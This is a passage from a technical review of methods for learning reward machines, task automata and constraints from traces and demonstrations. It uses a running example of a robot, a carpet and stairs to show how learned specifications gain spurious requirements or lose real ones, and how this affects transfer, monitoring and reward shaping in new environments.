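The two methods treat arrows that no trace uses differently. No trace uses an arrow from bare floor to the stairs, so Cone Lumping leaves it out, and the automaton rejects any sequence that needs it. A fewest-states search may point the arrow at any state consistent with the traces, and it chooses an accepting state because that saves a state.

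Faster methods can make the same choice. The search for the fewest states is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a method that merges states. It begins with a tree in which every observed sequence has its own branch, then tries to merge pairs of states and undoes any merge that contradicts the data. In House 1, the reward depends only on whether the latest label is "stairs", so the method merges all the states before the stairs without contradiction, and the resulting machine ignores the carpet. In general, though, the method may not find the smallest machine, and Xu and colleagues lose their guarantee of an optimal policy when they use it.

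That guarantee is a reason to prefer the fewest states, but not a reason to think that small machines are true. The true machine fits every episode, so a smallest fitting machine never has more states than the true one. Only finitely many machines have that many states or fewer, and the learner never returns to one that an episode has contradicted, so it must eventually stop revising. If episodes are long enough, the machine it stops at agrees with the true one on every attainable label sequence, but the proof does not cover other sequences.

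One of their experiments produced this outcome. A simulated vehicle had to drive between two points in a residential area, stopping for one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not stopping on priority roads. The learner used state merging and reached optimal policies within 100,000 training steps. In a typical run, its final machine differed from the true one but agreed with it on every label sequence that the map allowed, so the difference did not affect driving on that map. Xu and colleagues did not try the learned machine on another map.

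*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2021) gives an example like the doormat. Its automata have one accepting state, one rejecting state and arrows labelled with logical formulas. The learner also minimises the number of states. The task is to deliver coffee to an office, but in this grid every route to the office passes the coffee machine. The learner therefore returns an automaton with a single step, "reach the office". An agent that uses it in this grid still delivers coffee every time, although the automaton does not include coffee.

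The learner of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then chooses the smallest set of rules for the arrows, which settles some ties but not others. Suppose the coffee machine stands on the only tiled cell in the house. A formula that requires both coffee and tiles is longer than one that requires either alone, so the learner rejects it. But "reach the coffee" and "reach the tiles" are equally short, so choosing the smallest set does not favor the coffee.

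Furelos-Blanco and colleagues attribute the missing coffee step to learning only from traces that the agent can observe. In an extreme case they describe, a label switches on when the task is complete. The smallest automaton then checks only for that label and omits everything the agent had to do to produce it. To prevent such errors, they propose giving the learner impossible traces as examples to reject. They suggest that an agent could identify these traces using a model of its environment's dynamics.

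The proposal to reject every impossible trace works for the completion label, because an episode in which the label comes on before the agent has done anything should not count as success. It does not work as a general rule, because the learner would always pick the strictest candidate, which in House 1 requires the carpet. A learner can use a model of the dynamics to identify which traces are impossible, but not to determine whether they would count as success if they occurred.

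A preference for few states can also add a false requirement rather than omit a real one. In the example of the key upstairs and the lamp in the cellar, the specification with the spurious order has fewer states than the true one, so a learner that minimizes states returns it. Minimizing labels does not help, because both specifications use the same two labels and deleting either label gives wrong verdicts.

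Errors in the data can also produce extra steps. A learner that must fit every reward exactly has to treat random variation as part of the task. If the reward at the stairs varied slightly between episodes, such a learner in House 1 might tie the difference to the number of moves the agent spent on the carpet. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* reports that, with noisy rewards, existing methods either find no machine that fits or return a very large one. Its machines output probability distributions, so small variations no longer require new states. Mistakes about labels cause similar trouble. In the setting of *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, an agent with a wrong belief about the labels may receive rewards that no machine can fit, and the search then keeps adding states.

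### When the learner sees an optimal policy

Shehab and colleagues study a learner that knows the environment but never sees a reward. It observes an agent that already follows an optimal policy. The agent's objective includes a bonus for randomness, so the agent takes every action some of the time but favours the better ones. The learner knows the probability of each action in each cell after each attainable label sequence up to some length.

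Two reward machines are policy-equivalent with respect to a labelled MDP if their optimal policies give the same action probabilities in every cell after every attainable label sequence. This relation depends on the environment. A and A′, written as reward machines, are policy-equivalent with respect to House 1 because an agent standing on bare floor there heads for the stairs by way of the carpet, whether or not it has touched the carpet before. They would produce different behaviour in a house with a short bare route to the stairs and a carpet in a distant room.

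Shehab and colleagues' learner uses differences in behaviour to tell a reward machine's states apart. If the agent acts differently in the same cell after two label sequences, those sequences must have led to different states. The learner turns each such pair into a constraint for a SAT solver, looks for the machine with the fewest states, and then calculates rewards that would make the observed policy optimal. House 1 gives no constraint that separates p₀ from p₁, so this learner also leaves out the carpet.

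They prove that sequences of length |S|u² are enough, where |S| is the number of cells and u is an upper bound on the number of states in the machine. The reasoning is the same as for the episode-length bound when two task automata run together with the house. There are at most |S|u² combinations of a cell, a state of the true machine and a state of the learned one, so any conflict that shows up after a longer sequence also shows up after one within this bound.

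For a house of 25 cells and at most three machine states, sequences of length 25 × 3² = 225 are sufficient. For a learner that sees rewards, the bound from Xu and colleagues is 2^(|S|+1) × (n + 1) − 1 moves, where |S| is the number of cells and n is the number of states in the true machine. With 25 cells and n = 2, it is about 201 million. Neither figure is a practical requirement, and Shehab and colleagues often needed much shorter sequences. In one task, an agent had to patrol four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells. Sequences of length 6 were enough to recover the true machine, up to the names of its states, although the general bound was 256.

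With enough data, their learner is certain to find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. Their fourth example shows how different the two machines can still be. A robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles, which gives 60 possible arrangements. It must build arrangement a and then b without passing through d. The true machine has four states: one for the start, one for having built a, one for success and one for failure. After success, the robot earns 1 at every step. If it passes through d, it earns 0.2 at once and nothing afterwards.

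Once the robot has succeeded or failed, nothing it does can change its reward, so it moves at random. A run that builds a and then b therefore ends with the same random movement as one that builds a, passes through d and then builds b. The learner cannot distinguish the two runs, although the second has failed.

With sequences of length 8 and up to four states, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit. Some of these differ only in the names of their states. If the starting state is fixed, the other three can be named in six ways, so the solutions include at least 167 different machines, and knowing the right number of states was not enough to identify the right one.

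With a limit of three states, the solver found only one machine, up to renaming, and it is smaller than the true one. The robot behaves differently at the start, after building a, and after the task is over, so these situations need three separate states. Success and failure must then share the last one. Rewards on the arrows into that state can still favour b over d, but the state is the same whether or not the robot succeeded. Longer sequences would not separate the two outcomes, because the robot moves at random after both.

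Learning the labels as well gives the solver more freedom. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses similar constraints but infers the labelling function together with the machine's transitions. In House 1, such a learner would also have to infer whether the carpeted cell needs its own label. A designer can add prior knowledge about the machine as a further constraint. Such a constraint could preserve the mat step for the owner who wants clean wheels, if the designer already knew the mat mattered.

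## Why the narrower specification wins when learning from demonstrations

Shehab and colleagues' learner never sees a reward, but it knows how often the teacher takes each action in each situation. A more typical learner has only a handful of recorded runs, with few or no failures and nothing to mark when the teacher finished the task. The specification "anything counts as success" fits such data perfectly, so the learner needs a reason to prefer a more demanding one. The usual reason is that the demonstrations would be an unlikely coincidence if the teacher had wanted less. This reasoning favours narrow specifications, and it can lead the learner to mistake a feature of the house or a habit of the teacher for a requirement.

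### Credit for beating random actions

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) turn this argument into a formula. They treat a specification φ as the set of fixed-length episodes that complete the task. Let r be the probability that random actions satisfy φ, and t the probability that the teacher does.

The learner assumes as little as possible about the teacher beyond the rate t. By the principle of maximum entropy, the episodes that satisfy φ keep the relative frequencies they would have under random actions, and so do the episodes that violate it. Only the totals of the two groups change, from r to t and from 1 − r to 1 − t. If w(ξ) is the probability that random actions produce the episode ξ, then

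Pr(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) × t/r if ξ satisfies φ, and w(ξ) × (1 − t)/(1 − r) otherwise.

Now take n demonstrations, of which N satisfy φ. The factors w(ξ) are the same for every candidate specification, so they cancel in any comparison. The remaining score is

(t/r)^N × ((1 − t)/(1 − r))^(n−N).

The learner estimates t as N/n, which makes the score equal to exp(n × D), where

D = t ln(t/r) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − r)).

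D is the information gain, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the teacher's success rate over the random one. It has the same value for φ and "not φ", so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues require the teacher to do at least as well as random actions (t ≥ r). They give all candidates that meet this condition equal prior probability, so the score is proportional to the posterior probability. If every demonstration satisfies φ, the score is (1/r)ⁿ, which is at its minimum of 1 when random actions always satisfy φ and is large when they rarely do.

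Theorem 1 of the paper follows from this. Suppose that each specification in a series contains the one before it, and that the same demonstrations satisfy them all. Then t is the same throughout, while r can only grow, because random actions satisfy a wider specification at least as often as a narrower one. D falls as r rises towards t, so no specification in the series scores higher than the narrowest. (The inequality printed in Lemma 2 points the wrong way, but its proof establishes the decrease.)

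The theorem also covers imperfect teachers. Suppose random behavior satisfies the narrower of two nested specifications 10% of the time and the broader one 30% of the time. If six of nine demonstrations satisfy both and the other three satisfy neither, the narrower one wins by 3⁶ × (0.7/0.9)³, or 343 to 1.

If any set of episodes that contains every demonstration can be a candidate, this preference absurdly selects the set that contains only the demonstrations.

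### Ten walks across the carpet

Suppose a teacher gives ten demonstrations that each cross the carpet and then reach the stairs. All ten satisfy both automaton A ("reach the stairs") and automaton A′ ("step on carpet, then reach the stairs"). Random actions satisfy A in 10% of episodes. How often they satisfy A′ depends on the house, because some houses also have a route to the stairs without carpet.

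| Random successes that cross the carpet | Random rate of A | Random rate of A′ | Odds for A′ over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | (0.10/0.09)¹⁰, about 2.9 to 1 |
| Half | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1 |

In the first row (House 1), the search algorithm of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues breaks the tie in favour of A′. It works from narrow candidates to wide ones, and skips a candidate if at least as many demonstrations satisfy one of its immediate narrower neighbours. The search therefore never returns A if A′ is among the candidates. A learner that looks for the specification with the fewest states favours A by default.

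In the last row, the teacher could have avoided the carpet. If both routes were equally convenient, ten crossings out of ten would be good evidence that the carpet mattered, and odds of 1,024 to 1 would be reasonable. But suppose the teacher wants only to reach the stairs and crosses the carpet because that route is shortest. The formula has no term for a preference for short routes, so under A it treats each crossing as the result of a coin toss. The teacher's preference for the shortest route is then counted as evidence that crossing the carpet is required.

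A learner that knew the teacher's habits would draw a much weaker conclusion. If teachers with task A take the short route 95% of the time, ten crossings favour A′ by only (1/0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.7 to 1.

More demonstrations of the same kind make the error worse. In the last row, each new crossing doubles the odds for A′, so the odds exceed a million to one after 20 demonstrations.

### Why the published experiment recovered the right rule

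Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested their method on a grid with coloured tiles for lava, water, drying and recharging. The robot already knew that it had to recharge and avoid lava. A human operator gave five demonstrations to convey one more rule, that it must not recharge while wet. The algorithm searched 930 candidate specifications in about 95 seconds and needed to calculate the random rate of only 172. It returned exactly the intended rule, that a robot that has been in water must visit a drying tile before it reaches a recharging tile.

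The search succeeded partly because the designers had restricted what it could return. Each candidate combined the known half of the task with one short formula about the four colours. No candidate could refer to a position or a route, so none could list the five demonstrations or record which way the teacher usually turned. The candidates included the intended rule. Some of the other candidates were harmless, such as "be wet before entering lava", which places no extra restriction on a robot that already avoids lava.

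In the carpet example, a formula may mention the feature "carpet", so a grammar of this kind would allow A′. The experiment covers one task in one grid and doesn't measure how often a teacher's habit would outscore the true rule.

### A model of a teacher who reacts to chance

The maximum entropy model fits only environments without chance events, or teachers who choose all their actions in advance. Elsewhere it lets the predicted actions depend on outcomes that have not happened yet, which makes the imagined teacher too optimistic. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replace it with a model in which each action depends only on the history h so far:

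- Q(h, a) is the expected value of V after the teacher takes action a.
- V(h) = ln Σₐ exp Q(h, a), except at the end of an episode, where V is θ if the episode satisfies φ and 0 otherwise.
- The teacher takes action a with probability exp(Q(h, a) − V(h)).

The rationality coefficient θ measures how strongly the teacher pursues the task. The learner adjusts θ until the predicted success rate matches the observed one.

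In the main test, an agent on a grid of 64 cells slipped to the left with probability 1/32 at each move. The learner received six demonstrations of the full recharging task, including one failure in which the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. Of the eight specifications compared, the full task had the highest likelihood, about 160,000 (e¹²) times that of the next best. But the other seven were all made by dropping parts of the full task, so the right answer was also the narrowest, and a test like this cannot reveal a preference for specifications that are too narrow.

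In a house without chance events, the causal model gives the same probabilities as the earlier one, so it doesn't remove the carpet error. Suppose the teacher stands at a junction and can take only a carpeted route of 4 moves or a bare route of 12. Under A, both routes end in success and have the same value, so the model gives each a probability of one half. With θ = 10, ten crossings again favour A′ by just over 1,000 to 1.

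Two features of the causal model can reduce the error. First, Q averages over chance outcomes, so the model predicts that a teacher will avoid risky routes. If the bare route ran beside an open stairwell where robots sometimes fell, a teacher staying on the carpet would be weak evidence for A′.

The second is an extension that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia introduce to handle episodes of different lengths, not to address this problem. It lets an episode end at any step with a fixed probability, so long routes fail more often. With a 5% chance of ending at each move, the carpeted route succeeds with probability 0.95⁴, about 0.81, and the bare route with probability 0.95¹², about 0.54. For θ = 10, a teacher with task A then takes the carpet about 94% of the time, and ten crossings favour A′ by only about 1.9 to 1. The improvement depends on whether the chance of an early end reasonably approximates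 the teacher's actual dislike of long routes.

### Imagined failures and a prior for simplicity

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, use the causal model to search all task automata over a given set of labels, without a hand-written list of candidates. Their method, DISS, repeats three steps:

1. It samples a small automaton that agrees with a collection of labelled episodes, which is empty at first.
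2. It looks for an episode whose verdict, if reversed, would make the demonstrations more probable.
3. It adds that episode to the collection with the reversed verdict.

In the paper's example, an agent slips into water and then visits a drying tile before heading for the recharging tile. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, the detour would be surprising. DISS therefore labels the direct route a failure, and the next automaton has to reject it. When the designers supplied the "recharge and avoid lava" part, the search found a probable automaton containing the drying rule in fewer than six rounds.

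The same step can create the carpet requirement. If the teacher crosses the carpet when the bare route is equally attractive under A, DISS can label the bare route a failure. That label favors A′ over A, because only A′ rejects the bare route.

DISS limits such additions with a prior for simplicity. It gives an automaton a probability proportional to exp(−U), where

U = size + c × surprise.

Size is the length of the automaton's description, surprise is minus the logarithm of the demonstrations' probability, and c is a weight that the designer chooses. A′ has a longer description than A, so it is preferred only if it makes the demonstrations less surprising by enough to offset the extra length.

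In House 1, this prior breaks the tie in favour of A, however many runs there are. Where a bare route exists, the prior protects A only temporarily. If it favours A by 1,000 to 1, A′ overtakes A at the tenth demonstration when half of random successes cross the carpet, and at the 66th when 90% do. DISS ran on only one or two demonstrations, where a prior has the most influence.

Like the fewest-states rule, this prior drops the doormat step for the owner who wants clean wheels. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call good priors "essential to avoid over fitting" but leave open how to choose them.

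The automata that DISS learned differed from the true one in places where the grid and the time limit made the relevant sequences indistinguishable. Many of these automata had exactly the same value of U. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* describes this ambiguity as a fundamental limit of demonstrations, which only strong priors or other information can overcome.

### Places the teacher never went

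In constraint inference, the learner tries to work out what the teacher must avoid while pursuing a reward. Methods usually assume the learner knows this reward because, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a teacher follows a route ξ with probability proportional to exp(R(ξ)), where R is the total reward. Forbidding routes with a total probability of m makes each remaining route 1/(1 − m) times as likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

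If the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the optimal constraint set forbids every combination the teacher did not use. Scobee and Sastry suggest drawing constraints from a library of plausible ones, penalising large constraint sets, or adding constraints one at a time and stopping when the next one explains little. They use the last approach. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the penalty as a weighted trade-off between likelihood and the size of the constraint set.

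The known reward gives this method an advantage in the carpet example. If each move has a reward of −1, the bare route of 12 moves is e⁻⁸ times as likely as the carpeted route of 4, or about one in 3,000. Forbidding the bare route raises the likelihood of ten crossings by about 0.3%, too little to justify a new constraint under any sensible stopping rule. This advantage disappears if the teacher has a reason that the assumed reward omits, such as avoiding noisy floorboards on a bare route of equal length. The method also misses real prohibitions on actions the teacher would rarely take anyway. For this reason, it failed to detect a ban on one diagonal move in a simulated 9-by-9 grid.

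The learner inferred false constraints in that grid less often with more demonstrations and more often with a lax stopping rule. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor, which the learner divided into one-foot squares. The learner detected the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it.

Scobee and Sastry deliberately put legal and physical limits in the same category. They give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car may stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and below 4 m/s² because its engine can't accelerate it any faster. Recording both limits as constraints helps predict that car's behavior. For a car with a stronger engine on the same road, the acceleration limit would be a spurious requirement.

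Demonstrations of several tasks can rule out some false constraints. A teacher may avoid a cell on the way to one goal but cross it on the way to another, which shows that the cell is safe. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations from a teacher who pursues different known rewards in one environment while respecting the same constraint. The method alternates between training a policy for each task under the current constraint and choosing a constraint that penalises those policies as much as possible relative to the teacher.

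Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls for a penalty, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. With data from one task, the learner inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate learners and combining their results also failed, but one learner with data from all ten tasks recovered approximately the right maze.

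Kim and colleagues' proof guarantees learning the exact constraint only if there are as many distinct optimal policies as pairs of a state and an action, which means 100 in a house of 25 cells with four actions. None of these policies may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must keep the teacher from earning a higher reward in every task. They consider these conditions too demanding, and instead prove that enough randomly drawn tasks give good average results on new tasks from the same source.

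They also assume that every task has the same dynamics, which leaves an error that varying the goals cannot remove. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set, where something has already gone wrong, from the backward reachable tube, the larger set of states where failure has become inevitable. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. A careful driver at that speed never comes within 10 metres of a wall, so the demonstrations cannot show whether the rule is "do not hit the wall" or "do not be within 10 metres of it at 10 m/s".

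Qadri and colleagues prove that the two rules have the same optimal policies, because a driver never hits the wall if and only if the driver never enters a state from which a collision is inevitable. They also prove that an ideal learner recovers the larger set, the tube of all such states. Without a constraint, the learner's own policy visits every state, whereas the teacher visits every state outside the tube, so the learner marks exactly the tube as unsafe. Demonstrations of more tasks fill gaps in the teacher's coverage outside the tube, but under the same dynamics no safe demonstration enters the tube.

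Simulations of two cars avoiding a round obstacle supported the result. From about 200 tasks for each car, the learner marked a region similar to the calculated tube, and the region was larger for the car with less control over its speed and steering. Applying the larger region to the more agile car would make it needlessly cautious. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only the states forbidden in every case, but they have not tested this.

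Constraints can also depend on history. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such constraints as temporal logic formulas. It scores a formula by the share of the learner's own reward-seeking runs that violate it, gives zero to any formula that a demonstration violates, and subtracts a penalty for length. This again favours formulas that exclude a lot, but a formula gains little by forbidding behaviour that a reward-seeking learner would rarely produce.

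In new environments, ILCL violated the true constraint less often than the five methods Cho and colleagues compared it with. Four of those methods had violation rates above 85.9% on every task. ILCL's rate was still 63.3% on a task in which a gripper pushes a peg into a shallow hole. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to a measure that counts a single brief violation as a failure, and partly to a policy-training step that allows some violations in exchange for reward.

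A violation rate reveals missing requirements, but spurious ones show up only as lost reward. One of the learned peg formulas has both errors. The true constraint requires the peg to tilt beyond about 35° at some point while keeping contact with the hole and the gripper. The learned formula adds a spurious upper limit of about 39° on that tilt. It also misses part of the true constraint, since 11.2% of the runs that satisfied the formula still broke the constraint.

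## What the learned specification does in a new environment

An agent can use A′ in another house without changing the automaton. It forms the product of the new house with A′ and looks for the highest-value policy in that product. Its behavior then depends on where the new house has carpet, if any.

### The carpet step in other houses

In the first three examples below, the stairs are four moves from the start. Completing a task earns a reward of 1, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.95 for every move. An agent that walks straight to the stairs therefore has a true value (its value under A) of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, which is the highest any policy can achieve.

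Suppose first that the new house has no carpet. A′ starts in p₀ and can leave it only by reading "carpet", so the agent can never reach an accepting product state. Every policy therefore earns 0, and the agent has no reason to climb the stairs. If it breaks ties between actions at random, it may still reach them by chance. In a corridor of five cells with the stairs at one end and a wall at the other, this takes 20 moves on average. If it always breaks ties in favour of the same action, it may push against the wall forever.

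In another house, the only carpet is six moves from the start, in the opposite direction from the stairs. The agent walks six moves to the carpet and ten back to the stairs, which earns 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44, under both A and A′. This detour is optimal under A′ because the direct walk would earn nothing, but under A it earns 46% less than the direct walk.

The detour can also be dangerous. Suppose the way to the carpet crosses a ledge, and the robot falls off on 30% of crossings. It has to cross twice, so it completes the trip with probability 0.49, and the trip's value drops to about 0.22. Every policy that avoids the ledge earns 0 under A′, so an agent using A′ crosses it as long as it has some chance of success. A penalty for falling would deter it only if the penalty were above about 0.42, ignoring any discount on the penalty. An agent using A stays away from the ledge even without a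 penalty.

A missing requirement has the opposite effect, because it makes the task look easier. For example, the owner wants the robot to wipe its wheels on a mat before it enters the kitchen, but the robot has learned only "reach the kitchen". In the new house, the kitchen door with a mat is seven moves away and the one without is three moves away, so the robot uses the nearer door. That route has a value of 0.86 under the learned specification but 0 under the true one. The route over the mat has a true value of 0.70.

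| New house | What the agent does | Value by the learned specification | True value | Best possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carpet | Has nothing to aim for | 0 | Above 0 only by chance | 0.81 |
| Carpet in a distant room | Makes a detour of 12 extra moves | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Carpet beyond a ledge | Risks a fall twice | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen door without a mat | Enters with dirty wheels | 0.86 | 0 | 0.70 |

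The first three outcomes occur because the arrow for reading "stairs" in p₀ leads back to p₀. The reward machines of Parac and colleagues also have a rejecting state, which marks a failure the agent cannot undo. Since no episode in House 1 uses the arrow, a learner using such machines could point it to the rejecting state without contradicting any episode. The agent would then have to keep off the stairs until it had touched carpet. If rejection also carried a penalty, an agent in a house without carpet would have a reason to avoid the stairs altogether.

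The exact form of the spurious requirement also matters. The automaton that Cone Lumping extracts from House 1 requires the agent to be on carpet one move before it reaches the stairs. No trace can satisfy this requirement in the house where the carpet is ten moves from the stairs, so the agent earns 0 there, as it does in a house with no carpet.

### What a monitor would report

Suppose the owner monitors the robot with the learned automaton and records whether the automaton accepts each episode and how many moves each episode takes.

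In the house without carpet, the automaton accepts no episodes, so the problem is obvious. The owner can find it before the robot moves by searching the product for a reachable accepting state, which takes at most 75 checks with 25 cells and three automaton states. But failing this search does not show that the carpet step is spurious. If the owner who wants clean wheels moves to a house without a mat, an automaton that correctly requires the mat also fails, and the robot cannot do the task until someone lays a mat.

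In the house with a distant carpet, the automaton accepts every episode, and the robot's value is the highest that A′ allows. The owner might notice that episodes take longer than in House 1, but a larger house would also explain that. Where satisfying A′ requires crossing the ledge, about half of the attempts fail. The record shows that the robot fell, but it doesn't show that the robot could have done the task without crossing the ledge.

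A monitor that runs the learned automaton cannot detect a requirement that the automaton is missing, because it accepts every trace that the automaton wrongly accepts, however many episodes it checks. The robot also chooses its actions to make the automaton accept, so the monitor reports success more often as the robot gets better at the learned task.

If the specification contained a spurious requirement, a robot that happened to walk straight up the stairs would cause a false alarm, and a person who investigated the alarm could discover the mistake. But a robot optimised for B will seldom cause that alarm.

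To catch the dirty wheels, the owner needs something other than B, such as the true reward or a person who knows the task and reads the trace. A monitor that flagged every trace the training house could not produce would also catch them, but it would flag many harmless differences between the houses.

### Passing value estimates from one house to another

The agent can eventually learn that the carpet does not matter if it receives the true reward in the new house, but not if its only reward comes from the learned automaton. Methods for reusing automata differ in whether they give the agent the true reward.

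*Automaton Distillation* (Singireddy, Nwaorgu and colleagues, 2023) uses an automaton to transfer value estimates from a teacher agent to a student agent in another environment. The teacher learns Q-values, which estimate the total discounted reward from taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. Each stored experience includes the automaton's state. For every automaton state q and label σ, the method averages the teacher's Q-values over the experiences in which the automaton was in q and the agent's move produced σ. This gives one number, Q̄(q, σ), for each automaton arrow that the teacher used.

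The student learns its own Q-values, but its learning target is a mixture:

β × Q̄(q, σ) + (1 − β) × (the student's usual target).

The usual target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The teacher's weight β is 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of times the student has trained on that arrow, so it falls to one half after about 693 samples and to 1% after about 4,600.

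Singireddy and colleagues assume that teacher and student have the same objective and that both receive the automaton in advance. In their experiments, software generated the automata from temporal logic formulas. The teachers learned in 7-by-7 grids, and the students in separately generated 10-by-10 grids or in continuous spaces. In one task, the agent had to collect a key, a sword and a shield before it fought a dragon. On average over 20 trials, students in the grids learned faster than agents trained with four other methods, including ordinary Q-learning and a method based on reward machines. Students in the continuous spaces learned substantially faster than agents that started from scratch.

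Another of their tasks shows that the transferred values depend on the teacher's environment even when the automaton is right. The agent can finish the task with either one diamond or ten pieces of gold. The diamond route uses fewer arrows of the automaton, but the agent must first collect 30 pieces of iron, which takes a long time. Values calculated from the automaton alone favour the diamond because they are based on the number of arrows instead of the number of moves. The teacher's values also reflect how long each route took in the teacher's grid. Singireddy and colleagues therefore expect their method to work well when the best policies in the two environments follow similar paths through the automaton.

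They did not test an automaton with a spurious step, but the formulas show what one would do. Suppose the teacher learned in House 1 with A′, and the student is in the house with the distant carpet. In House 1 the stairs were one move beyond the carpet, so the teacher's value for stepping on carpet in p₀ is high. The student starts with that estimate, although its own carpet is ten moves from the stairs. The teacher has no experiences for the arrow the student most needs, reading "stairs" in p₀, so the average for that arrow is zero divided by zero. If a designer set this value to 0, the direct route would look worthless at first.

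In the experiments, the environment gave the student a reward of 1 for each item, 100 for completing the task and −0.1 for each time step. If the new house also rewards the student for reaching the stairs, the bias towards the carpet fades as β shrinks. Singireddy and colleagues prove that a version of the method that stores its values in a table converges to the optimal values regardless of the teacher's estimates, if β tends to zero and some standard conditions hold. A spurious step would then slow the student down but not change what it finally learns.

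In the paper's formal definition of the product, by contrast, the reward depends only on the automaton's state and the label. If A′ is that automaton, the optimal policy is the 16-move detour. Reducing the teacher's influence does not help, since the student's own rewards also require visiting the carpet.

If the learned specification is missing a requirement, the convergence proof no longer applies, even if the environment supplies the true reward. For example, an automaton for "reach the kitchen" has no state that records whether the robot has crossed the mat, so the reward depends on history that the product does not contain.

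### When the automaton also supplies the reward

Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use an automaton to rank episodes. They then train a reward model, which assigns a number to each action in each product state, so that higher-ranked episodes receive more total reward. The agent learns its policy from this model. This is meant to avoid choosing numerical rewards by hand.

One of their scoring rules is

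score = w₁ × (steps of the task completed in order) − w₂ × (distance to the next step),

with w₁ much larger than w₂. Suppose the task is A′, the house is the one with the distant carpet, and the weights are 100 and 1. Three possible episodes then score as follows:

| Episode | Steps completed in order | Distance to the next step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the carpet and stop | 1 | 10 | 90 |
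| Stay at the start | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Walk straight to the stairs | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The rule ranks the only episode that completes the true task last, below doing nothing, because the stairs are farther from the carpet than the start is. In a house without carpet, the rule cannot give a score because there is no next step to measure the distance to.

Alinejad and colleagues prove that their method learns a nearly optimal policy for the true objective. The proof assumes that whenever the automaton ranks one episode above another, the higher-ranked episode has a higher true return by at least some fixed margin. The table breaks this assumption, so the guarantee does not cover A′.

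A second scoring rule takes the teacher's average value for each arrow, calculated as in *Automaton Distillation*, and adds up these values for every arrow an episode uses. Alinejad and colleagues combined the two rules to test transfer on four tasks. The teachers learned in grids between 5 by 5 and 8 by 8, and the students in grids between 10 by 10 and 20 by 20, with extra obstacles or some of the task's items in new places. Students that used the teacher's values earned more reward per step than those that did not.

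Some of these students also mixed the teacher's values into their learning targets, with a weight that shrank over time. The reward in the rest of the target came from the reward model, not from the environment. With A′, that model would have learned from rankings like the one above. The carpet requirement would therefore remain even as the teacher's influence faded, because nothing in the student's training depends on the true reward.

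They also checked the second rule on 200 episodes of the dragon task. The scores correlated strongly with the agent's reward (r = 0.87). They then ran the agent's policy 50 times from the end of each of 200 partial episodes. Runs from the higher-scoring half completed the task 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the lower-scoring half. This is good evidence that the scores track progress through the automaton. However, the check counts a run as complete when the automaton accepts it, so an automaton with a spurious step could pass just as easily.

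*RLAF* argues in an appendix that transfer reduces the experience a student needs by a factor that grows at least in proportion to d₂/d₁, where d₁ is the number of dimensions in the teacher's environment and d₂ the number in the student's. For a move from 2 dimensions to 12, the ratio is 6. The derivation assumes that both environments share one automaton. The argument is that the automaton's arrows do not depend on how an environment represents its states, so the student has to learn only which states correspond to which arrows.

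The argument is loose. It compares exponential worst-case growth in d₂ with linear growth, and that comparison does not yield the ratio d₂/d₁. It also treats knowledge about arrows as transferable between environments, but the diamond and gold example shows that an arrow's value depends on distances in the teacher's environment. Alinejad and colleagues say they have not yet tested the theory in this appendix empirically. If the shared automaton is A′, any speedup helps the student learn the detour sooner.

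### Tests of learned automata in a second environment

Alinejad and colleagues mention that an algorithm could learn the automaton beforehand, but they supplied it in their experiments, as did Singireddy and colleagues, so neither set of results shows how errors in a learned automaton affect transfer. Experiments that measure this seem scarce, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The ILCL experiments tested learned formulas in new environments, but those formulas described constraints on a known reward, not the task itself.

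Much of the theory concerns a single environment. For example, the guarantee that Shehab and colleagues prove does not extend to a second MDP. The method in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* is also harder to transfer because the labelling function it learns covers only the states of the training environment. To use the reward machine in another house, someone would first have to label that house's cells.

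*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents a method that learns one machine for the environment's dynamics and another for its rewards. In one set of randomly generated environments, the state of the dynamics machine determined which positions the agent could enter, and the state of the reward machine determined the reward at certain positions. This separation could help with transfer, because a designer could keep the reward machine and discard the other. The reward machine could still contain spurious steps, since one with the carpet step would fit every reward in House 1. The paper measures the compactness of the learned machines by their number of states, which does not test whether they hold in other environments.

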